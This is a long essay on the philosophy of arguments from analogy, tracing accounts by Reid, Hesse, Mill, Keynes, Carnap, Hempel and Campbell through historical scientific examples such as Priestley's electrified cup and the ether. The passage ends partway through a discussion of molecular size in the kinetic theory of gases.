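# Reasoning by analogy: when it is justified, where it fails, and its use in judging new technologies

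## What an argument from analogy is

An argument from analogy starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that they are alike in some further way. A doctor who has seen a drug help one patient expects it to help another with the same complaint. A judge decides a new dispute the way an earlier court decided a similar one. People judging a technology with no track record, such as artificial intelligence today, compare it with electricity or nuclear weapons. Philosophers have studied such arguments since Aristotle, and they still disagree about whether the similarities give any reason to believe the conclusion and, if so, where that reason comes from.

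The familiar case is the source and the less known case is the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form of the argument roughly like this:

1. The source S is similar to the target T in certain known respects.
2. S has some further feature Q.
3. Therefore T plausibly has Q as well, or something similar to Q.

An argument from analogy is not deductive, because both its premises can be true and its conclusion false. The premises give the conclusion some support at most, and the amount varies widely from one example to the next.

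### Reid's planets and Hesse's table

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in this way that the other planets may have inhabitants. Like the Earth, they travel round the sun, get their light from it and are subject to the same law of gravity. Some turn on an axis and so have day and night, and some have moons. Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures of various kinds inhabit them too.

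The philosopher Mary Hesse, in a 1966 book on models and analogies in science, set out arguments of this sort in two columns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does the same for Reid, with Mars as the target:

| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| | has a moon | has moons |
| | revolves on its axis | revolves on its axis |
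| | subject to gravity | subject to gravity |
| Projected feature | supports life | may support life |

(Reid could not have put the moons of Mars in the table. Astronomers found them in 1877.)

A horizontal relation is a similarity or difference between the source and the target, and it runs across a row. A vertical relation runs down a column and connects features within one case, most often as cause and effect. If having a moon helps a planet to support life, that is a vertical relation in the Earth column, and anyone who argues from Mars's moons that Mars supports life needs a similar relation to hold in the Mars column. "Supports life" is the projected feature, the one the argument carries from source to target. Philosophers also call this feature the hypothetical analogy.

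In his 1921 treatise on probability, the economist John Maynard Keynes called the features that source and target are known to share the positive analogy, and those in which they are known to differ the negative analogy. The table above lists no negative analogy, which makes the argument look stronger than it is. Reid did mention that the planets orbit the sun at different distances and over different periods, but he drew no conclusion from these differences.

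*Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces an example from Hesse that shows how much a single difference can matter. Someone wonders whether humans live on the moon, as they do on the Earth. The positive analogy is that both are spherical, and the negative analogy is that the Earth has an atmosphere and the moon has none. Adding a dozen more similarities would not help the argument, because humans need air. That need is a vertical relation in the Earth column, and it makes the missing atmosphere decisive in a way that counting rows would not show.

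Hesse also distinguished two kinds of likeness. A material analogy, in her sense, is a likeness in observable features that people can notice before they have any theory of either case. For example, people saw that an echo resembles a reflection in a mirror long before they understood sound or light. A formal analogy is a match in mathematical or logical structure. For example, the equations for a copper wire and a water pipe have the same form, although the two objects don't look alike. The voltage difference along the wire equals the current times a constant resistance, Δv = iR, and the pressure difference along the pipe equals the volume of fluid flowing per second times a constant, Δp = V̇k.

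Formal analogies can be very strong. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a twisted structure by measuring the flow of water through a model, because the same equations govern both under some idealizations. Hesse nevertheless distrusted formal analogies. Her example was an elliptical membrane and a balancing acrobat. The same equation describes both, but they have so little else in common that the match is useless for prediction. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), thinks her view is much too restrictive because it undervalues the formal analogy between gravity and electric force, which has been one of the most productive in physics.

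### Priestley's electrified cup

The English chemist Joseph Priestley, whose *History of Electricity* came out in 1767, had an early success with that analogy. Benjamin Franklin had noticed that cork balls hanging inside an electrified metal cup were unaffected by its electricity, and asked Priestley to check. Priestley electrified a tin quart vessel and hung a pair of pith balls inside it, well below the rim, and the balls did not move.

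Priestley knew that Newton had proved a similar result for gravity. A hollow spherical shell exerts no net gravitational pull on anything inside it if gravity weakens as the square of the distance. A narrow double cone drawn through any point inside a uniform shell cuts out one patch of the shell on each side, at distances r₁ and r₂ from the point. The areas of the patches, and so their masses, are in the ratio r₁² to r₂². If the force falls off as 1/rⁿ, the two opposing pulls are in the ratio (r₁/r₂)²⁻ⁿ. When n is 2, this ratio is 1 whatever the distances, so the pulls of opposite patches cancel.

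A hollow shell exerts no gravitational force on an object inside it, and a charged vessel likewise exerts no electrical force on an object inside it. Priestley asked whether one might not infer from this that electrical attraction is "subject to the same laws with that of gravitation", and so weakens with the square of the distance. *Electricity in Warrington*, on the history website Revolutionary Players, reprints the passage.

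In Hesse's columns, gravity is the source and electric force is the target. The absence of force inside the hollow body is the positive analogy, and the inverse-square law is the projected feature. The likeness is unusual because it holds between a theorem about gravity and an observation about a tin cup. The inference also had two gaps. Newton's proof goes from the inverse-square law to the absence of force, but Priestley needed to infer the law from the absence of force. The proof also concerns a closed sphere, and the cup was open.

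Henry Cavendish dealt with both problems within a few years, as Jungnickel and McCormmach (2016) recount in *Electricity*. On the mathematical side, he showed that a charged particle inside a sphere would move toward the center if electric repulsion fell off faster than the square of the distance, and away from the center if it fell off more slowly. So if the force follows some power of the distance and there is no force inside the sphere, it must fall off as the square of the distance.

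To measure the exponent, Cavendish enclosed a conducting globe 12.1 inches across in a slightly larger conducting shell, connected the two with a wire, electrified the shell, removed the wire, opened the shell and held a pair of pith balls against the globe. The balls did not separate. To find out how small a charge they could detect, Cavendish put a sixtieth of the original charge on the globe, and the balls barely moved apart. From this Cavendish worked out that the exponent was within 1/50 of 2. Cavendish never published the result, and in the 1780s the French physicist Charles Augustin Coulomb established the law directly with a torsion balance. About a century after Cavendish's experiment, physicists at Cambridge repeated it with a better instrument and found that the exponent was within 1/21,600 of 2.

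### Why the form is not enough

Priestley turned out to be right. Nobody has found a living thing on any of the planets that Reid had in mind. Yet the two arguments have the same form. Norton takes a bare version of it from a 1936 logic textbook: one thing is P, a second resembles it in being M, therefore the second is P. Many other failed arguments fit this form just as well. The dark hollows on the moon resemble seas but hold no water. Lines on Mars resembled canals but were not canals. Nineteenth-century physicists concluded that light waves must travel through a medium, which they called the ether, because sound waves and water waves do. Their analogy looked strong at the time, so a warning to beware of weak analogies would not have helped them.

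In deductive logic, anyone who accepts "if p then q" and p may conclude q. This inference never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever p and q stand for. No one has produced a comparable rule for analogy, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is not even a plausible candidate.

A false conclusion does not prove that the reasoning was bad, since someone can weigh the evidence well and be unlucky. But Reid's argument and Priestley's differed in a way that a careful reader could have seen at the time. In Priestley's source column, a proof connects the law of force with the absence of force inside a shell. Nobody knew whether or how any of the features in Reid's source column contributed to life, and John Stuart Mill later rejected the argument because so much about the planets was unknown. The two arguments differ in their vertical relations, which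 the three-line form does not show.

### Probable, or worth investigating

"Plausibly", in the third line of the form, can mean two things. The arguer may be claiming that the conclusion has some probability. Reid claimed this explicitly, while warning that people tend to see more similarity between things than there is. Or the arguer may be claiming only that the conclusion has initial plausibility, meaning enough support to single it out for investigation from the many hypotheses that might be true, however probable it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Priestley's argument in this second way, which seems right because Priestley put his inference as a question.

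Initial plausibility can be enough to justify testing a hypothesis. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that the compound might share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The curved tails did not have to make that conclusion likely to justify the first animal tests.

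Archaeologists often cannot test an analogy's conclusion directly. Old clay pots from the Peruvian Andes have odd marks on their necks, and potters in Peru today use similar marks to tell their own pots from other people's when they share a kiln. Perhaps the ancient potters did the same. No one can ask them, so an analogy that only gives a reason to investigate further may not be much use. To be useful, it has to make its conclusion probable.

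Sometimes one author makes both claims at once. Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what was known of the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that this was reason enough to try whether it explained the facts. (Some historians dispute that Darwin's argument really worked this way.)

Probability has a precise theory, and Bayes' theorem is the part of it that matters most here. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. Write P(H) for the probability of H before the evidence comes in, and P(H | E) for its probability given the evidence. Then:

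P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Evidence confirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable, that is, when P(H | E) is greater than P(H). It follows from the theorem that this happens exactly when the evidence is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false (leaving aside hypotheses that are certain or impossible from the start).

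Bayes' theorem can be applied to Reid's argument with invented numbers. Someone gives life on Mars a probability of 10 percent and then learns that Mars turns on its axis. If 90 percent of inhabited planets rotate, and 90 percent of lifeless ones do too, the probability stays at 10 percent, so the similarity is real but doesn't support the conclusion. If only 30 percent of lifeless planets rotate, the probability rises to 25 percent. The result therefore depends on whether rotation is related to life. The arguer has to find that out separately and also supply the starting figure of 10 percent, because the theorem provides neither.

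A hypothesis can be confirmed in this sense and still probably be false, as one with a probability of 25 percent is. Confirmation also differs from initial plausibility, which concerns whether a hypothesis is worth investigating. A hypothesis with a probability of 2 percent can be well worth testing if the test is cheap and much depends on the answer, while one at 60 percent may not be. Someone who judges a hypothesis worth investigating can then assign it a probability, but the probability alone does not show that it is worth investigating.

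Philosophers have given four main accounts of what supports the last row of Hesse's table. Mill thought that resemblance is itself evidence, so every shared feature not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion somewhat more probable. Many mid-twentieth-century empiricists held that an analogy can only suggest a hypothesis, and that support has to come from testing it. Hesse in the 1960s, and Bartha since, held that a good analogy takes a connection already known in the source and applies it to the target. Norton holds that the support comes entirely from background facts about the particular case, and that there is no general logic of analogy.

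## The view that resemblance is itself evidence

Most writers on analogy since Aristotle have assumed that likeness is itself evidence, and that the more two things have in common, the more reason there is to expect them to be alike in some further way. Everyday reasoning seems to work this way. If someone has bought several pairs of shoes of one brand and style, and all of them stayed comfortable and wore well, the next pair probably will too. The philosopher Stephen Barker (1989), in *Reasoning by Analogy in Hume's Dialogues*, uses this example to argue that the buyer doesn't need a general law. "All shoes of this brand wear well" is very likely false, and a few pairs may not establish even that most do. The buyer can still be fairly confident about the next pair because it is so much like the others.

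### Hume's rule

In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the sceptic Philo says that people are completely sure the next stone will fall because the case is exactly like earlier ones. But "where-ever you depart, in the least, from the similarity of the cases", the evidence weakens in proportion. Someone who has seen blood circulate in frogs and fishes has a strong presumption, though only a presumption, that it circulates in humans. The inference from animals that sap circulates in plants is much weaker, and Philo adds that the people who hastily drew it turned out to be wrong.

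Philo uses the rule against the argument from design. His opponent Cleanthes holds that the world resembles a great machine, with its parts finely adjusted to one another, and that it therefore had an intelligent maker, as machines do. Philo replies that people can be certain a house had a builder because they have experience of builders making houses. He adds that nobody has any experience of how worlds begin, and that the universe is so unlike a house that the argument can offer at most "a guess, a conjecture, a presumption".

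Cleanthes objects that by this standard nobody could believe that the Earth moves, since there are no other earths to compare it with. Philo answers that the moon and Venus are other earths, that both turn, and that all the planets go round the sun. So he accepts arguments from analogy when the likeness is close enough.

Later in the *Dialogues* Philo points out that the world is also like an animal or a plant, and that plants grow from seed. As Barker reconstructs the reply, anyone who thinks the likeness to a machine is good evidence of a designer should think the likeness to a plant is about equally good evidence of a seed, so neither argument can be strong. The reply works well against Cleanthes, but it also suggests a difficulty for Hume's rule, because almost anything resembles many other things, and those likenesses support different conclusions.

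### Mill's nine out of ten

Mill argued that a likeness counts as evidence even when nobody knows whether it has anything to do with the conclusion. The projected feature presumably depends on some property of the source, but we don't know which one. Any property that we don't know to be irrelevant might be the one, so each of these that the target shares makes it more likely that the target has the projected feature too.

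A simple example with invented numbers shows how resemblance could be evidence. Suppose the projected feature depends on exactly one of ten properties of the source, and each is equally likely to be the one that matters. If the target has nine of the ten, the chance that it has the one that matters is 0.9. Mill, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described analogy as "a competition between the known points of agreement and the known points of difference". Under his rule, if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in another is also 0.9.

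Benjamin Franklin's 1749 argument about lightning is about as good as this kind of reasoning gets. Franklin listed twelve respects in which lightning agrees with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the color of its light, its crooked path, its speed, its noise and the fact that metals conduct it. Pointed metal attracts the fluid, but nobody knew whether it also attracts lightning, and Franklin knew of no causal connection between this property and the twelve on his list. He argued that since the two agreed in every respect anyone could compare, they probably agreed in this one too. He called for an experiment, and those carried out in 1752 proved him right.

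Mill gave hardly any weight to Reid's argument for life on other planets, even though Mill's own rule also seems to favor it. He thought some planets resembled the Earth in more known ways than they differed from it, but he discounted this because people knew only a tiny part of what there was to know about the planets. He was happy to use the rule on a newly discovered plant or animal, where botanists and zoologists already knew a great deal. So the 0.9 applies only if the known properties make up a reasonable share of the whole.

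Counting properties is a serious problem because the result depends on how they are divided. Suppose Mars and the Earth have three known similarities (both orbit the sun, both rotate and both have polar ice) and one known difference (Mars has no oceans). Three out of four gives a probability of 0.75. If we replace "orbits the sun" with "moves in an ellipse", "has a year" and "gets its light from the sun", the planets agree in five properties out of six, and the probability rises to 0.83. A critic can do the same with the difference, listing no oceans, no rivers and no rain, which with the original three similarities gives three out of six, or 0.5. Both changes alter the probability without adding any information about Mars. The invented case of the ten properties has the same weakness, because it gave every item an equal chance of being the one that matters. Splitting one item into three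 makes twelve items and raises that item's share from a tenth to a quarter.

### Harrod's urn

In *Foundations of Inductive Logic* (1956), the economist Roy Harrod tried to give Mill's rule a sound statistical basis. He treated the known properties of the source as a random sample of all its properties. The properties are like balls in an urn, each white if the target shares that property and black if it doesn't. Learning about the source and target is like drawing balls from the urn.

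If exactly half the balls in a large urn were white, ten random draws would produce nine or more white balls only about 1 percent of the time (11 chances in 1,024). Someone who has drawn nine white balls and one black one therefore has good reason to think that most of the balls are white, unless they already had strong reason to think otherwise. The next ball will then probably be white.

If the properties we know were a random sample, even Mill's complaint about Reid would no longer apply. A random sample can be informative however large the population is. A poll of a thousand people, for example, works about as well for a country as for a city. Our ignorance of most of a planet's properties would therefore not matter much.

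The known features of Mars were far from a fair sample, however. In 1785 astronomers knew only what they could see from the Earth, mostly how Mars moved and how it looked through a telescope. Any planet would have shared many of those features with the Earth. Whatever determines whether something can live on Mars was much harder to see, and therefore much less likely to be in the sample.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection about bias, that the person presenting an analogy is always partisan. An advocate picks out likenesses and a critic picks out differences, as people on both sides do when they compare AI to other things. This is unlike drawing balls from an urn, where nobody looks at the color before picking. Two opponents could partly correct for the bias by agreeing on a list of likenesses and differences, but in 1785 even an agreed list about the planets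 would have been limited to what astronomers could see.

### Keynes on the variety of the world

Keynes had already offered a deeper justification, which also bears on what to count. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) he supposed that an object's almost innumerable visible properties all arise from a limited number of underlying "generator" properties. Properties with the same generators form a group and occur together. On this view, a metal's shine and its ability to conduct heat and electricity would belong to one group, because they all come from electrons that move freely through the metal.

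If the number of groups is finite, any two sets of properties have a nonzero chance of belonging to the same group. So if the source has both sets and the target is known to have the first, there is some chance that the target also has the second because the two come together. A longer and more varied list of shared properties raises this chance, because it probably takes in more of the generators, while claiming more about the target lowers it. Keynes could therefore explain why similarities should add support and why modest conclusions are safer than ambitious ones.

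This reasoning depends on what Keynes called the limitation of independent variety, the assumption that no object is so complex that its qualities fall into infinitely many independent groups. Keynes argued that this assumption needs only an initial probability above zero, which the regularity people find in the world can then raise. He did not claim to know that it is true. He also saw that a property might have different generators in different cases, as when one surface shines because it is metal and another because someone has varnished it. He therefore thought it might be better to conclude that a particular thing probably has a feature than that everything of its kind does.

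Keynes thought the argument from analogy was good enough to establish that other people have minds. Each of us knows that some of our own acts go with conscious states, and we see others acting in similar ways. But he thought we are unusually confident in this argument because we seem to know directly that our own conscious states cause some of our acts. That causal link is a vertical relation in Hesse's sense, so even Keynes's best example relies on more than resemblance.

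Generators would solve the counting problem in principle, since three properties with the same generator would count once, but someone has to find the generators. Keynes himself criticized Francis Bacon for supposing that the basic elements of things "lie upon the surface", and a person comparing Mars with the Earth has mostly surface properties to work from.

Keynes's proof also has a mathematical flaw. He expected differences to weaken an analogy by degrees. But Hesse pointed out in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that on Keynes's assumptions known similarities raise the probability of the conclusion only if there is no negative analogy, meaning no real difference between source and target. If there is one, the probability does not change. Nearly every analogy that people argue about includes such a difference, so the proof applies to almost none of them.

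### Carnap's attempts at repair

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap ran into the same trouble with the far more detailed inductive logic he published in the 1950s. His system assigns a hypothesis a probability on given evidence, and a number λ controls how slowly that probability responds to new instances.

Take two yes-or-no properties, being a metal and conducting electricity. Together they divide samples into four kinds, which the system treats as equally probable at the start. Each observed sample then makes its own kind more probable. Suppose the first sample is a metal that conducts, and the second is also a metal. The probability that the second conducts is

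(λ/4 + 1) / (λ/2 + 1)

With λ at 4, this is 2/3, up from 1/2. But if the second sample is not a metal, it must be either a non-metal that conducts or one that doesn't, and the first sample is no more evidence for one kind than for the other. The probability therefore stays at 1/2. It would stay there even if the two samples agreed in nine further properties, because a single difference puts them in different kinds.

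The philosopher Peter Achinstein (1963), in *Variety and analogy in confirmation theory*, argued that Carnap's methods could not deal adequately with analogies between instances. Suppose we want to know whether the metal rhodium has some new property. It should matter whether we have found that property in platinum, a very similar metal, or in oxygen, but in Carnap's system it makes no difference. Hesse, in *Analogy and Confirmation Theory* (1964), argued that a user of Carnap's system could therefore learn from experience only by ignoring part of the evidence, because two real things, unlike the balls in a textbook bag, almost always differ in some known respect. Taking the ignored evidence into account would undo everything the user had learned.

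By then Carnap had outlined a second system, which averages two ways of calculating. One treats every combination of properties as a separate kind, as before. The other treats each property on its own, so that a first sample that conducts makes it more probable that the second does, whatever else they differ in. A second number, η, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each. Hesse proved that with three properties a natural extension of this system behaves as an analogy should. With λ at 4 and η at 1/2, for example, her formulas give the following results when the source has the projected feature:

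| Target compared with source in the other two properties | Probability that it has the projected feature |
|---|---|
| agrees in both | 68% |
| agrees in one, differs in one | 55% |
| differs in both | 54% |

The starting figure is 50 percent, so even the last row is a small increase. These results show that someone can let likeness count by degrees and still obey the laws of probability. But the percentages depend on λ and η, and the samples don't determine what those numbers should be.

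In his last work, Carnap turned to similarity between properties themselves, known as analogy by similarity. If many observed things are orange, that may make it more probable that the next will be red, a nearby color. Calculating this requires a measure of how far apart two properties are. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, objects that such a measure is rarely available and that even colors can be arranged in many ways. Carnap thought the influence of analogy was usually very small and faded as instances accumulated. Theo Kuipers, Patrick Maher and Jan-Willem Romeijn have since worked on the problem, but Pietsch finds no agreement among them. Hill and Paris (2013) proposed another principle in *The Counterpart Principle of Analogical Support by Structural Similarity*.

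### Swans and line segments

Better measures of likeness would not remove Achinstein's best-known counterexample, from 1964. Achinstein compares swans with line segments, matching "has the same color as" among swans with "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among segments. The two relations have the same logical structure. Every swan has the same color as itself. If one swan matches a second in color, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. The same is true of segments and length.

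Swans of the same color often gather in groups. The formal match between swans of the same color and line segments of the same length is perfect, but it gives no support to the conclusion that such segments also gather in groups.

A follower of Mill could fairly reply that Mill counted only likenesses we don't already know to be irrelevant. We know that swans flock for reasons unrelated to the logic of "same color as", so he would have rejected this argument. But that reply depends on knowledge about swans, and someone who lacked it could not tell from the likeness alone that the argument was worthless.

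Such knowledge can even turn a likeness into evidence against the conclusion, which no rule that simply adds up similarities can allow for. Mill's example was the moon, which as far as anyone could tell lacked the air and water that life as we know it needs. He reasoned that anything living there must depend on the ways the moon differs from the Earth, so each further resemblance makes life there less likely.

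A more modest claim than Mill's 0.9 is still defensible. When there is reason to think that the projected feature depends on some of the properties in question, but nobody knows which, a further likeness adds some support. A botanist is in this position when a new plant closely resembles a familiar one, because long experience shows that the characteristics of plants tend to go together. Franklin was in roughly the same position. Nobody can defend an exact figure in either case.

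People can still judge that one argument from analogy is better than another. Barker points out that Philo and Cleanthes make progress without a formula by comparing the argument from design with arguments whose strength is easier to judge, such as the inference that blood circulates in humans because it does in frogs, or that sap circulates in plants because blood does in animals. Mill thought investigators should test the conclusion of an analogy when they could, and wrote that even a faint analogy could be of the greatest value if it suggested an experiment.

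## The view that analogies only suggest hypotheses

Many empiricist philosophers of the mid-twentieth century accepted Mill's point that even a faint analogy can suggest an experiment, but rejected his claim that likeness is itself evidence. They did so partly because physicists had compared light and electricity to machines for much of the nineteenth century, and some of those comparisons had failed.

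### Duhem in the factory

In 1884 the British physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, told an audience that he was never satisfied until he could make a mechanical model of a thing. His colleague Oliver Lodge advised readers of a book on electricity to imagine a liquid embedded in a jelly. In this picture, conductors were holes and pipes in the jelly, an electrical machine was a pump, and a discharge was the jelly bursting.

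The French physicist Pierre Duhem complained in 1906 that he had opened Lodge's book expecting the orderly "abode of reason" and found himself in a factory. Duhem had started out as a "convinced partisan of mechanism", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, but had come to think that a physical theory should be a set of precise mathematical statements from which the experimental laws follow. Liston (2017) writes in *Duhem* that Duhem opposed theories that try to explain phenomena and favored ones that give a natural classification of them. Lodge's pulleys and drums add nothing to such a theory, and the reader has to understand them before getting to the electricity.

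The models were also inconsistent with one another. Kelvin pictured molecules one way to explain the elasticity of crystals and a very different way, as nested metal spheres joined by springs, to explain how matter disperses light. He didn't believe that matter contains springs, so it would have made no sense to ask him for evidence of them.

Duhem accepted analogies between equations, and praised Georg Ohm for applying the laws of heat conduction to electricity. The philosopher Carl Hempel later pointed out that Kelvin's and Lodge's mechanical models, when they worked, also obeyed laws of the same form as those of the thing they represented. The two kinds of analogy differed in how exact the match was and how much it covered.

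### The ether

The most famous failure was the ether, the medium that physicists inferred for light by comparing it with sound and water waves. Light vibrates across its direction of travel, and waves of that kind pass through solids but not through the body of a liquid or gas, so the ether had to be rigid. It also had to be incompressible, because otherwise it would carry lengthwise vibrations that nobody had observed. But the planets move through it without slowing down, so it had to be frictionless too. *The Ether and Ponderable Matter*, a chapter in an old history of science, says that rigidity and incompressibility are conceivable enough, but that it is difficult to combine them with the lack of friction.

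In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether by comparing beams of light that traveled at right angles to each other. The effect was less than a twentieth of what they expected. In 1905 Albert Einstein published a theory that had no use for an ether, and physicists gradually stopped believing in it. (Galison, in *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, warns against textbooks in which Einstein simply generalized from experiments like this one.)

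The comparison with sound was half right. Physicists still use the mathematics of waves to describe light, but the medium that was supposed to carry the waves turned out not to exist. In 1850 the medium must have seemed the safer part of the comparison, since a sound wave is just air in motion. Duhem's preference for equations over mechanical models therefore looks wise in hindsight. But James Clerk Maxwell used mechanical analogies to reach the equations of electromagnetism, and the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann thought Maxwell deserved more credit for inventing those analogies than for the mathematics.

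Another comparison with sound misled physicists about atoms. A glowing gas gives off light at a limited number of sharp frequencies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some nineteenth-century physicists took atoms to be something like tuning forks and searched these frequencies for musical patterns. Three of the four main lines in hydrogen's visible light have frequencies in the ratio 20:27:32, and in 1871 George Johnstone Stoney took them for the 20th, 27th and 32nd harmonics of a single vibration. The fourth line doesn't fit this pattern, and quantum theory eventually explained all four differently. The analogy did harm by influencing what physicists looked for over many years, even if nobody ever treated it as proof.

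### Discovery and justification

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced two terms that let empiricists accept that analogies are useful while denying that they are evidence. The context of discovery covers how a scientist comes up with a hypothesis, and the context of justification covers how well the evidence supports it. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by the fire and dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream belongs to the context of discovery, and a chemist who wants to know whether benzene is a ring should instead check whether a ring accounts for the way benzene reacts.

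Reichenbach, Carnap and Hempel were leaders of logical empiricism, a movement that tried to use modern logic to state how scientific claims relate to experience. Carnap and Hempel developed an account of scientific theories that later philosophers named the Received View. *The Received View and Its Images* (Lutz 2024) sets out its main assumptions. On this view, a theory is a set of sentences in formal logic, a calculus. Some of its words describe what people can observe, such as the reading on a thermometer, and have their meaning directly. Words like "molecule" get whatever meaning they have from sentences that connect them, perhaps through several steps, to the observational words. To explain a law is to deduce it from the theory. On the simplest account of confirmation that fits this view, an observation supports a theory if it follows from the theory and turns out to be true.

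Carnap and Hempel's picture of a theory leaves out where the theory came from and where it might go next. Lutz stresses that this was deliberate, because they wanted to reconstruct a theory as it stands at one moment in order to judge it. Their low opinion of analogy followed almost automatically from this approach.

Carnap wrote in 1939 that a model has "no more than an aesthetic or didactic or at best a ..." and that nobody needs one to apply a physical theory successfully (quoted in Abrantes 2004, *Models and the Dynamics of Theories*). He had in mind relativity and quantum theory, which physicists were using with great success although no one could build a mechanical model of either. In later lectures he called the ability to visualize "a psychological matter, entirely irrelevant to physics", but allowed that pictures often help a scientist to think.

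The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite gave the most detailed account of models within this tradition. He held that a model and a theory share a calculus and need share nothing else, and that their terms get their meaning in different ways. In a billiard-ball model of a gas, we already know what a ball is, and we work out from there how a boxful of balls will behave. In the theory of the gas, we start from pressures and temperatures that we can measure, and "molecule" gets its meaning through the consequences we draw about those measurements. Someone who confuses the model with the theory will assume that whatever is true of balls is also true of molecules. Braithwaite wrote that using models therefore requires "eternal vigilance". He also thought that analogies could only suggest how to extend a theory, since history shows that some of their suggestions were valuable and others led to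 dead ends.

### Water pipes and wires

Hempel made the most careful case in 1965, using the copper wire and the water pipe. The pipe obeys Poiseuille's law, which covers a liquid flowing fairly slowly through a narrow round pipe, and the wire obeys Ohm's law. Written out in full, they are:

V̇ = (πr⁴ / 8μl) × Δp

i = (πr² / ρl) × Δv

In both, r is the radius of the pipe or wire and l is its length. The liquid's viscosity is μ, and the metal's resistivity is ρ. For a given pipe and a given wire, everything in brackets is constant, so the two laws have the same simple form. The match extends to length, since doubling l halves the flow in both. When two sets of laws have the same form, Hempel called the match a nomic isomorphism.

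The analogy between liquid flowing through a pipe and current flowing through a wire fails for the radius. Doubling the radius of the pipe multiplies the flow by 16, while doubling the radius of the wire multiplies the current by only 4. Liquid clings to the pipe's wall and moves fastest in the middle, so a wider pipe lets the liquid move faster as well as giving it more room. A steady current spreads evenly across the wire, so a thicker wire only gives it more room. Applying all of Poiseuille's law to electricity would therefore give badly wrong predictions of the current in thick wires.

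Suppose someone asks why a certain wire carries 3 amperes. The battery supplies 6 volts, the wire has a resistance of 2 ohms, and by Ohm's law the current is 6 divided by 2. To show that the wire behaves like a water pipe, a physicist must already know Ohm's law, and can then use it to explain the current without mentioning pipes. Hempel concluded that for the purposes of explanation analogies are "inessential and can always be dispensed with" (quoted in Gamboa 2008, *In Defense of Analogical Reasoning*).

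Hempel's argument is convincing about explanation, but it applies only once both laws are known. Priestley knew the law for gravity and was looking for the law for electricity. Ohm, in Duhem's example, borrowed from heat conduction, so the law Hempel used to show that analogies are dispensable came partly from an analogy.

Hempel would not have disputed this, because he gave analogies a large role in discovery. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, for instance, compared purposeful human movement with a machine that corrects its own errors by feedback. Engineers knew that such machines can fail by swinging back and forth ever more wildly. Wiener and Bigelow asked whether people ever fail in that way, and found that some patients who reach for an object overshoot it and swing uncontrollably.

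Hempel also saw a practical use for shared laws once they are known. An engineer designing a large waterworks can test the design of its pumps and pipes on a small, cheap electrical circuit. Measurements on the circuit strongly support conclusions about the waterworks. Hempel's view accounts for this easily, since the engineer relies on known laws for both systems.

One of Hempel's own examples shows that analogy can do slightly more than he acknowledged, because a likeness can refute a claim that something is impossible. Around 1911 the French biologist Stéphane Leduc grew plantlike shapes from purely chemical ingredients. They took in material, expelled waste and repaired some damage. Hempel objected that this did not explain how plants grow, because Leduc could not state the laws that shaped his own growths, let alone show that plants obey the same ones. But he agreed that the growths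 refuted the claim that no merely physical or chemical system could do such things.

### Campbell and the size of molecules

In that essay Hempel was partly answering the English physicist Norman Campbell, who in 1920 had treated analogy as part of a theory. Campbell divided a theory into a "hypothesis", which describes things like molecules, and a "dictionary", which links the hypothesis to measurements. Abrantes notes that this anticipates the Received View in some respects. Campbell also required the hypothesis to resemble known laws. He called analogies "an utterly essential part of theories" and rejected the idea that scientists could discard them once a theory was built.

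To show this, he invented a worthless theory. It has four made-up quantities, a, b, c and d, where a and b are constant and c always equals d. In the theory's dictionary, (c² + d²)a is the electrical resistance of a piece of pure metal and cd/b is its absolute temperature. Since c equals d, the resistance is 2c²a and the temperature is c²/b, and dividing the resistance by the temperature gives 2ab, a constant. The theory therefore entails that a pure metal's resistance is proportional to its absolute temperature, which is roughly true over a wide range. No physicist would take the theory seriously. Campbell said that a schoolboy could produce such theories by trial and error, and he thought this one lacked an analogy.

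Hempel agreed that the theory was worthless but gave a different reason, that it entails nothing testable except the one law it was built to entail. A good theory accounts for many laws. To show this, Hempel built a rival theory in which resistance is k₁a/b and the reciprocal of temperature is k₂b/a, where k₁ and k₂ are fixed numbers. Multiplying the two gives a constant, so the same law follows. Both formulas have the form of Ohm's law, yet the theory is as useless as before, so Hempel clearly has the better argument.

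Campbell's other argument, about how theories change, is stronger. The kinetic theory treats a gas as a vast number of tiny elastic bodies moving in a box. In the simplest version, the bodies have no size. That version could not account for measurements of viscosity in gases, so physicists gave the molecules a diameter. In Abrantes's account of Campbell, this was a "natural extension of the old theory", because elastic balls have a size, and comparing molecules to them had suggested that molecules might have one too.

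Viscosity depends on size because of collisions. When one layer of a gas slides past another, molecules wander between the layers and carry momentum with them. How far they carry it depends on how soon they hit other molecules, and mere points would never hit each other. For balls of mass m, average speed v and diameter d, a standard approximation is:

μ ≈ mv / (3√2 πd²)

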